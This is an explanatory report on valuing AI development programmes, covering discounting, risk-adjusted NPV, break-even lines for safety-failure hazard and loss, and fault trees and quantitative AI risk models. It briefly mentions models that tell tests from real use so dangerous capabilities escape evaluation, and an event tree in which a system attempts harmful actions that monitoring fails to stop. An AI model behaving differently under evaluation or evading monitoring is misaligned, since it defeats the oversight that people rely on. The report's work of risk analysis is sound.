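# Valuing AI development programmes when the main downside is a safety failure that is hard to bound

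## What is being valued, and why is its downside hard to price?

An AI development programme is a multi-year effort to develop and then operate an AI system. Its backers fund it in stages and can stop it at any stage. Valuing the programme means combining everything it will cost and earn into one figure, in today's money, so that a board or a government can decide whether to start it, continue it or spend the money elsewhere. Companies have long valued mines and new medicines this way. The calculation is much harder when the worst outcome is a safety failure, meaning a discrete event in which the AI system causes severe harm and the programme ends. Nobody can state with confidence how likely that event is or what it would cost, and those two numbers may determine whether the programme's value is positive or negative.

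### The stages, and when the money moves

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose system. They collect and clean data, then train a base model on it, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. They refine the model by alternating between further training and tests until the results meet their specification. They then add the filters, tools and interface that make a usable product, deploy it to their own staff, customers or both, and monitor it.

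A coarser division into research, training at scale, testing, internal use and release is enough for a valuation. Each stage costs money and yields information. Small-scale research shows whether a method works at all, and a full-size run shows whether it still works at that size. Bengio and colleagues note that the steps overlap in practice, so the clean breaks are a simplification for the valuer's convenience, though they have some basis in how developers operate. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and gives each its own safeguards: sandboxed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal deployment, and protection against misuse and misalignment at scale once outsiders can use the model.

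Most of the income arrives only after release, but spending starts years earlier. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, and developers commit far more to keep training and serving such systems. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed to pay the computing supplier SpaceXAI up to $120.5bn over terms that extend into 2029, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). That comes to about $3.1bn a month once all the capacity is in place, compared with Anthropic's average total revenue of about $2.7bn a month in the first half of 2026.

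### Discounting and expected value

A dollar that arrives in three years is worth less than a dollar now, because a dollar in hand could earn a return in the meantime. The discount rate is that yearly return. At 10 percent, $1 grows to $1.331 in three years, so a firm promise of $1.331 in year 3 is worth $1 today. The net present value (NPV) of a project is the sum of all its future gains and costs after the valuer has reduced each one in this way. Suppose a project costs $100m now and pays $150m in year 3:

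Value today of the payment = $150m ÷ 1.10³ = $112.7m

NPV = $112.7m − $100m = $12.7m

If the same payment arrived in year 6 instead, it would be worth only $84.7m today, and the delay alone would leave the project with a $15.3m loss.

So far the payment is certain. To allow for the chance that it never comes, the valuer multiplies each gain and cost by the probability that it occurs and adds the results to get the expected NPV, which drug developers call risk-adjusted NPV. With an 80 percent chance of the $150m and a 20 percent chance of nothing, the expected NPV is 0.8 × $112.7m − $100m, or about −$9.8m. The project breaks even if the chance of payment is roughly 89 percent.

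This project will either gain $12.7m or lose $100m, so it cannot return its expected value. That value is the average over a long run of similar projects, and a firm that holds fifty of them can rely on it far more safely than a firm that holds one.

Some valuers instead raise the discount rate for projects that look dangerous. When the risk is uncertain income, this does roughly what they want, because it reduces the income's present value. But the higher rate, though meant to be cautious, also makes a future disaster look smaller. A loss of $100bn in year 6 counts as $56.4bn today at a rate of 10 percent, but only $33.5bn at 20 percent. Attaching a probability to the loss itself avoids this problem, provided that someone can estimate the probability.

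### Ordinary risks and the safety failure

Most programmes that disappoint do so in familiar ways. The trained model is weaker than its developers hoped, a data centre opens late, or customers buy less than forecast. These setbacks are common, and managers can usually respond by cutting the next round of spending. At worst, the backers lose what they have put in and what they have contracted to pay. The contracted payments can be large. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* (2026) reports a warning in Anthropic's prospectus that slow growth could strain the company's liquidity, because many of its infrastructure costs are fixed while its revenue depends largely on usage. But the contracts state the amounts, so they can be added up.

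A safety failure has no such ceiling. A programme that cost $20bn could cause harm worth $1bn or $1tn, and nothing in its budget indicates which. Such a failure is rare and may come suddenly, from a system that had worked well and earned money until that day. Some of the harm, above all deaths, is irreversible. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026) quotes the same prospectus's warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". To include such a failure in an expected NPV, the valuer needs its probability, size and timing, and has none of them.

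The probability of an AI safety failure is hard to estimate. Engineers can estimate the chance of a reactor accident by listing the ways components fail and working through the combinations. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that such methods suit nuclear and aerospace engineering because people can specify and bound the failure modes there. A general-purpose AI system in an open-ended environment can fail in ways that nobody thought to list. Testing is of limited help. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that a model's behaviour in the laboratory is unlikely to give certainty about what it will do elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous capability could escape notice before deployment. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI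 training* (September 2026), OpenAI treats the structured safety arguments of other industries as an aspiration. It acknowledges that making them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

California's SB 53, as Jackson and colleagues summarise it, concerns risks that could plausibly contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or more than $1bn in damage. This sets a minimum size for the event but no maximum. Doubt about size also compounds doubt about probability, because the expected loss is the product of the two. If one analyst puts the yearly chance of a failure at 1 in 10,000 and its cost at $10bn, and another puts them at 1 in 100 and $1tn, they differ by a factor of 100 on each input. Their expected losses are $1m and $10bn a year, which differ by a factor of 10,000.

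The timing of a failure affects the valuation in two ways. Discounting reduces the weight of later losses. At 10 percent, $100bn of harm has a present value of $82.6bn if it occurs in year 2 and $56.4bn if it occurs in year 6. An early failure also destroys more of the income that the programme would otherwise have earned. The probability of failure can also change from year to year. Jackson and colleagues list rapid growth in capability among the features that distinguish AI from older safety-critical industries, because an improvement in the system can abruptly change that probability. Better safeguards could lower it.

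### Known odds, uncertain odds and deep uncertainty

The word "uncertain" covers several states of ignorance, and a method that works in one may fail in another. The odds of a fair die are known. With a bag of red and black balls in an unknown proportion, a player can estimate the odds well by drawing a ball, noting its colour and putting it back a few hundred times. But if somebody may be swapping the bag between draws, and the players disagree about which colours it could contain and what a red ball is worth, more draws will not settle much.

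Writers on decision theory label these states in conflicting ways. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) calls the die a case of risk and the bag a case of ambiguity, in which the probabilities are unknown but knowable in principle. It reserves "uncertainty" for ill-defined settings where even the possible outcomes are unknowable. *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning* (2022), a paper on automated planning that maps its categories to those of the economist Frank Knight, counts the first bag as risk too, since statistical inference can recover the odds. The labels matter less than the underlying test of whether obtainable data would close the gap in knowledge.

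For the hardest case the usual term is deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of long-term policy, define it as a condition in which analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of the following:

- the model that connects the main driving forces to the outcomes
- the probabilities to put on the key variables in that model
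- the value to place on the alternative outcomes

The words "cannot agree on" widen the definition of deep uncertainty to cover cases where every party has a firm estimate, but the estimates conflict and nobody has evidence that would compel the others to change theirs. A decision-maker can always state a probability as a degree of belief, but the uncertainty remains deep because a board doesn't learn the odds by adopting one person's belief.

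An AI safety failure meets every part of the definition. Jackson and colleagues describe the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of their key parameters as contested, and a developer and the people its system might harm have no particular reason to value the outcomes alike. The programme's ordinary risks are more like the bag of balls. A single valuation therefore has to combine numbers that differ greatly in reliability, and theorists dispute whether expected value is the right rule for the least reliable ones.

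### The record that drug developers have

Drug development is the natural comparison, because it also requires years of spending before any revenue, in stages that each have a high chance of failure. People who value drug programmes can draw on a long record of past outcomes. In *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*, Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) used data on 21,143 compounds in trials between January 2000 and October 2015, and found that 13.8 percent of the development programmes that entered the first phase of human trials went on to win approval. The rate ranged from 3.4 percent for cancer drugs to 33.4 percent for vaccines against infectious disease, so a valuer can use the rate for the class that most resembles the project.

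Even here, the estimate depends on the method of counting. Wong and colleagues traced each programme along its whole path and filled in trials that must have taken place but were missing from the data. When they instead worked phase by phase and left those trials out, as earlier researchers had done, the same records gave 6.9 percent. The two estimates differ by a factor of two, which is uncomfortable for an investor but still leaves a usable range. The failure rate has also been fairly steady over time. *Need for NAMs* (2026), a review of drug attrition, assembled 25 publications on candidates that entered human trials from 1963 onwards, and its follow-up, *Six decades of evidence* (2026), puts the clinical failure rate at between about 80 and 91 percent for the whole period.

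There is no comparable class of finished AI projects. Drug trials also pass through distinct, predefined tests that regulators require, so one drug programme's second phase resembles another's. A new generation of AI models, by contrast, may differ from the last in the abilities that make it dangerous.

The drug figures also cover only the risk that is easier to price. They count medicines that never reached the market, whose sponsors lose roughly what they spent on development. An AI safety failure would be more like an approved medicine that went on to cause mass harm, and trial success rates can't be used to estimate that risk. An equally good record for AI would improve estimates of the ordinary risks in a valuation but do little for the estimate of safety-failure risk.

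### Whose ledger

The cost of a safety failure depends on whose losses are counted. Suppose a failure does $500bn of harm, the company responsible is worth $100bn, and its insurance policy has a limit of $1bn. The insurer loses $1bn, and the owners can generally lose no more than their $100bn. Society as a whole bears the full $500bn, most of which appears in neither the insurer's losses nor the owners'. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* argues that standards written for an organisation's own risks fit advanced AI poorly because the risk extends beyond the developer to society. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, similarly argues that the company's prospectus covers little of the risk to people other than investors. The gains also depend on whose are counted, since users may get more from a system than they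 pay for it.

### The example programme

This report compares the methods using one invented programme with illustrative figures. A developer spends $10bn now on research, which has an 80 percent chance of success. If the research succeeds, the developer spends another $10bn in year 1 on scale-up (training at full size and testing), which has a 75 percent chance of success. If that works too, the system earns $12bn a year in years 2 to 6. The discount rate is 10 percent. The developer stops if either stage fails, having lost $10bn if research fails or $20bn if scale-up fails, before discounting.

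Each earning year also carries a hazard h, the chance of a safety failure in that year if none has happened yet. A failure costs an amount L, wipes out that year's income and ends the programme. A failure in year 2 therefore forfeits all five years of income, while one in year 6 forfeits only the last. The example keeps h the same in every earning year and assumes no hazard in the earlier stages, although a real system could cause harm during training or testing. L is the loss to whoever is doing the valuation, so a company and a government may use different values of L even if they agree on every other figure.

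## How is the expected net present value worked out?

Drug developers have a standard way to work out the expected NPV of a project that can end at any of several stages. The method works well for the example programme until the system starts to earn revenue. After that, the possibility of a safety failure adds two inputs, h and L, and there is no trial record for either.

### The drug developers' formula

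Svennebring and Wikberg (2013), in *Net present value approaches for drug discovery*, credit the method to the work of Stewart, Allison and Johnson, who published *Putting a price on biotechnology* in 2001. The risk-adjusted NPV (rNPV) is the sum, over every cash flow n, of

Cₙ × (R₀ ÷ Rₙ) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ

Here Cₙ is the cash flow, r is the discount rate and t is the year in which the cash flow occurs. R₀ is the chance at the start that the project will complete every stage, and Rₙ is that chance once the project has reached cash flow n. R₀ ÷ Rₙ is therefore the chance of reaching cash flow n. If a project has a 60 percent chance of completion at the start and a 75 percent chance once it reaches year 1, its chance of reaching year 1 is 0.60 ÷ 0.75, or 80 percent.

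The probabilities apply to costs as well as income, because a developer that stops after a failed trial doesn't pay for the next one. WIPO's *Intellectual Property Valuation in Biotechnology and Pharmaceuticals* (2025), a guide from the UN agency for intellectual property, gives the example of an invented cystic fibrosis drug about to enter human trials. Its three trial phases and the regulator's review have success rates of 60, 40, 80 and 90 percent, so the drug has a 17.3 percent chance of reaching the market. The third phase costs $24m, but there is only a 24 percent chance that the first two phases will succeed and the company will have to pay for it, so the calculation includes a cost of $5.8m before discounting. At a discount rate of 10 percent, the drug's rNPV, counted up to the year of peak sales, is $70.45m.

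In practice, valuers take the success rates from past trials. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives figures for 2014 to 2023 from the data firm Citeline. In that period, 47 percent of programmes passed the first phase, 28 percent the second and 55 percent the third, and 92 percent of those that then applied won approval. Multiplying these rates gives a programme entering the first phase a 6.7 percent chance of approval. *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal* (Roland, 2026) reports that industry-wide success rates in 2025 were unchanged from the year before.

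These inputs are disputed. The 6.7 percent is close to the 6.9 percent that Wong and colleagues got by counting phase by phase, and about half of what they got by tracing whole programmes. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, list bias in the phase-by-phase method among the faults of earlier benchmarks. They instead compare the number of drugs entering the first phase with the number approved. The chance of approval also varies by disease. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts it at 19.1 percent for blood disorders and 4.5 percent for respiratory disease. A valuer who picks the wrong figure may be out by a factor of two to four, though better records can reduce this error.

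### The example programme with no safety failure

The example programme has a simpler structure than a drug programme. The probability that both stages succeed is 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so the sum includes 60 percent of each year's income.

| Year | Cash flow ($bn) | Probability | Value today at 10% ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | −10 | 1.0 | −10.00 |
| 1 | −10 | 0.8 | −7.27 |
| 2 | +12 | 0.6 | +5.95 |
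| 3 | +12 | 0.6 | +5.41 |
| 4 | +12 | 0.6 | +4.92 |
| 5 | +12 | 0.6 | +4.47 |
| 6 | +12 | 0.6 | +4.06 |
| **Total** | | | **+7.54** |

The expected NPV is about +$7.5bn, which is the average of three outcomes weighted by their probabilities. In today's money, the developer loses $10bn if research fails (a 20 percent chance), loses $19.1bn if scale-up fails (another 20 percent) and gains $22.3bn if both succeed (the remaining 60 percent).

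Moderate errors in these inputs don't change the decision. If research has a 70 percent chance of success instead of 80, the expected NPV is still +$5.3bn. Yearly income would have to be about 30 percent below forecast, at $8.4bn, for the expected NPV to fall to zero.

### Adding the failure

The hazard h changes what each earning year is worth. To collect the income of the kth earning year, the system must get through k years without a failure, which has probability (1 − h)ᵏ. For the failure to strike in that year, the system must survive the k − 1 years before and then fail, which has probability (1 − h)ᵏ⁻¹ × h. The expected value of the kth earning year, which is calendar year k + 1, is therefore

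0.6 × [(1 − h)ᵏ × 12 − (1 − h)ᵏ⁻¹ × h × L] ÷ 1.1ᵏ⁺¹

Adding up the five earning years and subtracting the $17.27bn of expected costs gives, for a hazard of 1 percent a year,

Expected NPV = 6.85 − 0.0203 × L (in $bn)

A safety failure lowers the programme's value by only $0.69bn through forfeited income, from $7.54bn to $6.85bn. The further reduction from the loss it causes, L, can be much larger. At the start, the programme has a 2.9 percent chance of ending in a safety failure (0.6 × 4.9 percent), and discounting reduces the weight on L to 0.0203. The programme is therefore worth +$4.8bn if L is $100bn and −$13.5bn if L is $1tn. Its value is zero when L is about $337bn.

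At a hazard of 0.1 percent a year, the same steps give an expected net present value of 7.47 − 0.00206 × L, and the break-even loss rises to about $3.6tn.

Both results assume that the hazard is the same in every year the system operates. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast developers should advance AI when the catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, calls this state hazard, the danger that accrues for as long as a model of a given capability is in the world. The paper distinguishes it from step hazard, the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. A step hazard changes the calculation even when the overall chance of failure is the same. If the full 4.9 percent chance fell at the start of the first earning year, it would put all five years of income at risk and bring the harm forward, and the break-even loss would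 drop from $337bn to about $260bn.

### The break-even line

A valuer who cannot put a number on h or L can still work out which pairs of values give the programme an expected net present value of zero. These pairs form the break-even line.

| Hazard per earning year | Expected NPV before subtracting L ($bn) | Break-even L | h × L at break-even ($bn a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 7.53 | $36.4tn | 3.6 |
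| 0.1% | 7.47 | $3.6tn | 3.6 |
| 1% | 6.85 | $337bn | 3.4 |
| 2% | 6.18 | $155bn | 3.1 |
| 5% | 4.26 | $45bn | 2.3 |
| 10% | 1.38 | $8bn | 0.8 |

The last column hardly changes for hazards up to about 1 percent. In this range, the programme is worth starting if the expected harm, h × L, is below roughly $3.5bn in each earning year. At higher hazards this threshold falls, because the lost income starts to matter too. When h is a little under 13 percent, the programme only breaks even if L is zero.

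That boundary helps when somebody quotes a probability for a whole period instead of a year. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites a worked example from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the probability of the catastrophe is 75 percent over a period of full-speed AI takeoff. Spread evenly over the programme's five earning years, that would mean a yearly hazard of 24 percent, and the programme would lose money even if the failure harmed nobody.

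The break-even line extends the idea of an internal rate of return to two unknowns, h and L. The internal rate of return is the discount rate at which a project's expected NPV is zero, and valuers often report it and then ask whether their own cost of capital is lower. In WIPO's cystic fibrosis case, the rate of return is about 35 percent and the cost of capital is 10 percent. The example programme's rate of return is about 23 percent if there is no safety failure. With a break-even line, a board only has to decide which side of the line the true values of h and L fall on, which is easier than estimating them exactly.

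It also shows which disagreements matter. The two analysts whose expected losses were $1m and $10bn a year fall on opposite sides of the line, so they disagree about whether to start the programme at all. If the second analyst had put the loss at $100bn instead of $1tn, the expected loss would have been $1bn a year, and the two could have agreed to go ahead without resolving their remaining differences.

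A single line can look more precise than it is, though. It depends on all the ordinary inputs, and the margin it measures is small compared with the cash flows that produce it. If yearly income is 20 percent below forecast, the break-even loss at a 1 percent hazard falls from $337bn to about $100bn. A band, with one edge for good sales and the other for poor ones, would show this uncertainty more honestly. Even that band may be narrow compared with the uncertainty about h, which has to come from an argument about how the system could fail, and about L, which depends on whose losses count.

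The line also assumes that after releasing the system, the developer runs it for all five years or until it fails. The table leaves out the value of being able to stop earlier.

### How a hazard acts on income

Raising the discount rate can reduce expected income by the same amount as including a hazard. Each extra year of waiting multiplies expected income by 1 − h for survival and divides it by 1 + r for time. With r at 10 percent and h at 1 percent, the combined factor is 0.99 ÷ 1.10 = 0.90, the same as for a discount rate of 11.1 percent with no hazard. For small hazards, the valuer can approximate this rate by adding h to r.

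Other fields use the same equivalence. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* gives the example of a lender, who should charge interest in line with the borrower's chance of default in each period. *Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026) compares discounting in biology, economics and machine learning. It treats the hazard of never collecting a reward as the most important of three sources of discounting, ahead of plain impatience and changes in the standard against which people measure the reward.

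The UK government builds such an allowance into its own appraisals. HM Treasury's *Discounting* (2026) sets a standard discount rate of 3.5 percent a year after inflation. One percentage point of this is for "catastrophic risk", such as disruption from natural disasters not directly connected to the project, and includes a small premium because benefits tend to rise and fall with national income. The allowance suits a hazard like a flood, because the flood would have done its other damage without the project and only the project's lost benefits need to be counted. In an AI safety failure, the programme causes the harm, so the valuation has to count that harm as well.

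### What a higher rate does to a loss

Adding h to the discount rate accounts for the forfeited income but leaves out L. Some valuers also add a large margin to the rate for danger. At a rate of 20 percent, the example programme is worth +$1.3bn when the calculation includes no safety failure, so it would pass this test whether L was $1bn or $10tn.

Including L in the sum and also raising the discount rate is no better. At a hazard of 1 percent, raising the rate from 10 to 20 percent cuts the value before harm from $6.85bn to $0.81bn, but it also cuts the weight on L from 0.0203 to 0.0147. For losses below about $1.08tn, the programme looks worse at the higher rate, as a cautious valuer would want, but only because its discounted income is smaller. For larger losses it looks better, so the higher rate, which was meant as a safety margin, favours the programme when the possible harm is greatest.

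When the harm comes long after the income, a higher discount rate can reverse the decision. Suppose the example programme has no hazard in the earning years but, if the developer releases the system, there is a 10 percent chance that it causes $1tn of harm in year 20. At a 10 percent discount rate, the expected harm has a present value of $8.9bn and the programme is worth −$1.4bn. At 15 percent, the present value of the expected harm falls to $3.7bn and the programme is worth +$0.4bn. A board that raised the rate out of caution would therefore approve a programme it would otherwise have turned down.

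Finance theorists have known for decades that raising the discount rate to account for risk can make a project with a large final bill look better. Kastro and Kulakov (2021), in *Conceptual Problems in the Use of Risk-Adjusted Discount Rate*, retell an example by William Beedles. A project costs $5,000, returns $11,500 a year later and ends with a clean-up bill a year after that. The bill averages $6,600 and may be $400 higher or lower. At 9 percent the NPV is −$4.63. If the bill could instead be $1,400 higher or lower, with the same average, the project is riskier. But a valuer who raises the rate to 11 percent to reflect that risk gets an NPV of +$3.65, which makes the project look worth funding.

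Theorists disagree about the remedy. Some would discount risky costs at a lower rate than safe ones, so that risk gives them more weight. In *The Sign of Risk for Present Value of Future Losses*, Hanley and Keen (2022) prove, for streams of climate damage, that if losses grow faster than forecast, discounting the forecast losses gives the true present value only if the rate is lowered. The algebra is right, but it concerns a forecast that was too low. A valuer who suspects the forecast is too low can raise it, and a lower rate gives no guidance on how much to raise it.

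The argument for using one discount rate for payments in both directions applies only when both sides can trade the payment. Miles and Choi, whose argument Kastro and Kulakov set out and reject, reasoned that if the payer valued a future payment at more than its recipient did, a trader could deal with both and collect the difference until the two values met. That may hold in financial markets, but the victims of a safety failure have no contract that they could trade.

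The dispute matters less once the valuer accounts for the danger in the cash flows. WIPO recommends this for drugs, because a single inflated discount rate hides how much of the reduction in value comes from risk and how much from the cost of capital. Beedles proposed a related method, which replaces each uncertain cash flow with the certain sum that the valuer considers equally good or bad, then discounts that sum at a risk-free rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review for HM Treasury, would have the discount rate reflect only how far off a benefit is and how closely it moves with the general wellbeing of society. They would keep the Treasury's one percentage point, but as a premium for the risk that comes from moving with society's wellbeing, and would adjust a project's expected benefits for its chance of becoming obsolete.

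Their second criterion leaves one proper reason to adjust the rate. For projects that pay off mainly in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness, Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5 percent instead of 3, because a pound is worth more to a society that has just become poorer. The same reasoning would give extra weight to a harm that struck in bad times or was large enough to cause them, so it supports only a lower rate for such a harm.

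### A lasting hazard that nobody knows

So far h has been a known number. Suppose instead that the system is equally likely to be entirely safe or to have a hazard of 2 percent a year, and that whichever is true stays true. The average hazard is 1 percent, and putting that into the formula gives nearly the right answer over five years. The chance of survival is 95.2 percent, while the formula gives 95.1 percent. The gap grows over longer periods.

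| Years | Survival if h is surely 1% | Survival if h is 0 or 2%, with equal odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 68.2% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 50.9% |

Unsafe systems tend to fail over time, so long survival is evidence of a low hazard. After five years without a failure, the chance that the system is safe has risen only from 50 to 53 percent. After fifty years it is 73 percent, and the expected hazard for the following year has fallen from 1 percent to about 0.5 percent.

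The general rule, for any spread of possible hazards and any number of years n, is

average of (1 − h)ⁿ ≥ (1 − average h)ⁿ

The two sides are equal when n is 1 or when h is certain. Otherwise the left side is larger, because (1 − h)ⁿ falls more slowly as h rises, so a hazard below the average raises the chance of survival more than one equally far above lowers it. The proportional gap is roughly (nσ)²/2, where σ is the standard deviation of h, as long as the result is small. In the example σ is one percentage point, so the gap is about 0.1 percent over five years and 12.5 percent over fifty. The gap also depends on the hazard staying the same from year to year. If it were drawn independently each year, at 0 or 2 percent with equal chance, the probability of survival would be exactly the same as with a certain 1 percent hazard.

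*Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) recounts Sozou's 1998 result that if the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with average k, the chance of surviving t years is 1 ÷ (1 + kt). With k at 1 percent, this is 67 percent after fifty years. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) extends the result to the wider gamma family of distributions, in which the expected hazard keeps falling as long as no failure occurs. *Hyperbolic Discounting of the Far-Distant Future* (2017) restates Martin Weitzman's result that someone unsure which constant discount rate is right should discount the most distant outcomes at the lowest rate that could be right, so only the most favourable case counts in the far future. HM Treasury applies a version of this idea when it lowers its standard rate to 3 percent after year 30 and 2.5 percent after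 year 75, citing uncertainty about the future values of the rate's components.

For the example programme, with five earning years, uncertainty about the hazard has little effect. Replacing a hazard known to be 1 percent with equal odds of 0 and 2 percent raises the break-even loss from $337bn to $344bn. Perhaps surprisingly, this uncertainty makes the programme look slightly better, because the average stays at 1 percent while the spread widens on both sides.

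In practice, uncertainty about h usually changes its average. An analyst whose best guess is 1 percent, but who could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, might give equal weight to 0.1, 1 and 10 percent. The average of those is 3.7 percent, because the high figure adds far more than the low one takes away. If the hazard were known to be 3.7 percent, the break-even loss would be $71bn. Allowing for the spread around that average raises the break-even loss to $80bn, still less than a quarter of the $337bn the analyst would have reported using only the best guess.

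## How does a probability tree turn a safety failure into a number?

To use the break-even line, a board needs a rough estimate of the hazard, h. There are no past failures to count, so analysts split the failure into smaller steps, estimate the probability of each and combine the estimates.

### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree works backwards from a failure. The analyst puts the failure at the top, writes the events that could cause it below, then the causes of those events, and so on. Logic gates join the levels. An AND gate means that every event below it must happen, while an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. An event tree works forwards from an initial event, such as a burst cooling pipe, and splits in two at each point where a safeguard could hold or fail. According to Jackson and colleagues, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study was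 the first to apply both on a large scale.

The arithmetic at an AND gate is a product in which each probability assumes that the earlier events have happened:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

For two independent routes with probabilities p and q, an OR gate gives 1 − (1 − p) × (1 − q).

The event tree below covers one earning year of the example programme. Its probabilities are invented, like the programme's other figures, and it assumes at most one serious attempt a year.

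| Step | Probability, given the steps before |
|---|---|
| The system attempts a seriously harmful action, on its own or for a user | 20% |
| Monitoring fails to stop it in time | 25% |
| The action takes effect in the outside world | 40% |
| The harm is severe enough to end the programme | 50% |

The product is 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.01, a hazard of 1 percent a year. The tree also includes milder outcomes. In 80 percent of years there is no attempt, in 15 percent monitoring stops one, in 3 percent the action has no effect, and in 1 percent it does limited harm. A developer would therefore see stopped attempts 15 times as often as failures. Experience could correct the estimates for the early steps but would leave the last two largely untested.

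A fault tree for the same failure could include a second route. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance each year that thieves copy the model, and a 25 percent chance that they then cause severe harm with it. This route has an annual probability of 0.5 percent, and the OR gate gives a total of 1 − 0.99 × 0.995, or about 1.5 percent. The break-even loss falls from $337bn to about $217bn.

### SaferAI's six steps

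The research organisation SaferAI has developed a way to base such trees on data where data exist. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, start from this equation:

risk = frequency of the first event × probability that the whole sequence follows × harm

In the example tree, a serious attempt happens 0.2 times a year, the other three steps follow with a combined probability of 0.05, and the harm is L. The hazard is therefore 0.01 a year, and the expected harm is 0.01 × L a year. At that hazard, the break-even line gives a limit on expected harm of about $3.4bn a year.

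The programme ends at its first failure, so when attempts are frequent, the valuer has to convert the equation's result into the chance of at least one failure a year before using it as h. If each of 20 attempts a year has a 5 percent chance of failure, the equation gives an average of one failure a year, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

The method has six steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** The analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack. In the cyber case this gave 560 combinations, from which they kept a small set that was plausible and representative.
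2. **Split each scenario into parameters.** For misuse, these are the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each step succeeds and the damage from a success. The analysts find the steps by working backwards from the harm.
3. **Estimate the baseline.** This is the risk if attackers make no real use of AI, and it comes mainly from historical rates and incident reports.
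4. **Choose indicators.** These measure what an AI system can do. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks.
5. **Estimate the uplift.** Experts say what value each parameter would take if a given benchmark task were the hardest that the AI system could do. They answer alone, discuss their answers and then revise them.
6. **Aggregate by simulation.** A computer draws a value for every parameter from the range that one expert gave, calculates the risk, and repeats this many times to build up a distribution.

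The baseline matters in a valuation because criminals would do some of the damage anyway, and only the additional damage counts against the programme. As a small check on their reviewers, Murray and colleagues also falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one cybersecurity expert, along with the reasons for them. The expert objected to all three.

Analysts must decide how finely to split a scenario. Smaller steps are easier to estimate and to match with a benchmark. But each split leaves out some ways the attack could succeed that an expert judging the whole attack would have allowed for, and experts estimating the parts may picture different attacks.

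Because simulation draws on the whole range, it avoids the error of multiplying best guesses, which tend to be the most likely values and not the averages. For quantities with no natural upper limit, SaferAI uses a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If an attacker makes between 1 and 15 attempts a year and the most likely number is 2, the average is 4, twice the most likely number. With three independent factors skewed in the same way, multiplying the most likely values would give only one eighth of the average product.

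### What the method found for cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by the most capable states. It takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and measures AI capability with two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software flaws.

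The team approached 43 specialists, and nine took part. Each had to give 50 estimates for a single scenario, ransomware against small firms. For the other scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered in the roles of five experts. One human specialist checked its answers for implausible values.

With AI as capable as the best systems of October 2025, expected yearly harm was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and amateur phishing showed the largest proportional rise. With AI that could do every task in the two benchmarks, the estimates were significantly higher still. No single factor of the four (attackers, attempts, success and damage) drove the increase in every scenario.

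In the other two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and state espionage, the expected harm fell below the baseline. The language model's stated reason was that AI tools would get in a skilled attacker's way. Murray and colleagues found that the drop also came from the model often giving narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same.

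In the ransomware scenario for small firms, the specialists' and the language model's probabilities differed by less than 6 percent on average, but the model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. These gaps multiplied, so the specialists' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the model's. A tenfold gap could easily move the example programme across the break-even line. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers, which they offer as a way for experts to identify disagreements.

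### Bands instead of single values

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts the nuclear industry's methods without asking for precise probabilities. Assessors place each scenario in one of nine likelihood levels, from at least 1 in 10 down to less than 1 in a trillion, and one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. A table then converts each pair into a risk level from 0 to 9.

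To find scenarios, the assessors go through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge, its access to the world and the parts of society it could affect. For each item, they ask what harm would become possible if that item alone reached its highest plausible level. They trace paths forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. A simple path has three terms: the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance that the misuse leads to harm. Murray and colleagues split such a path into more terms but cover fewer scenarios.

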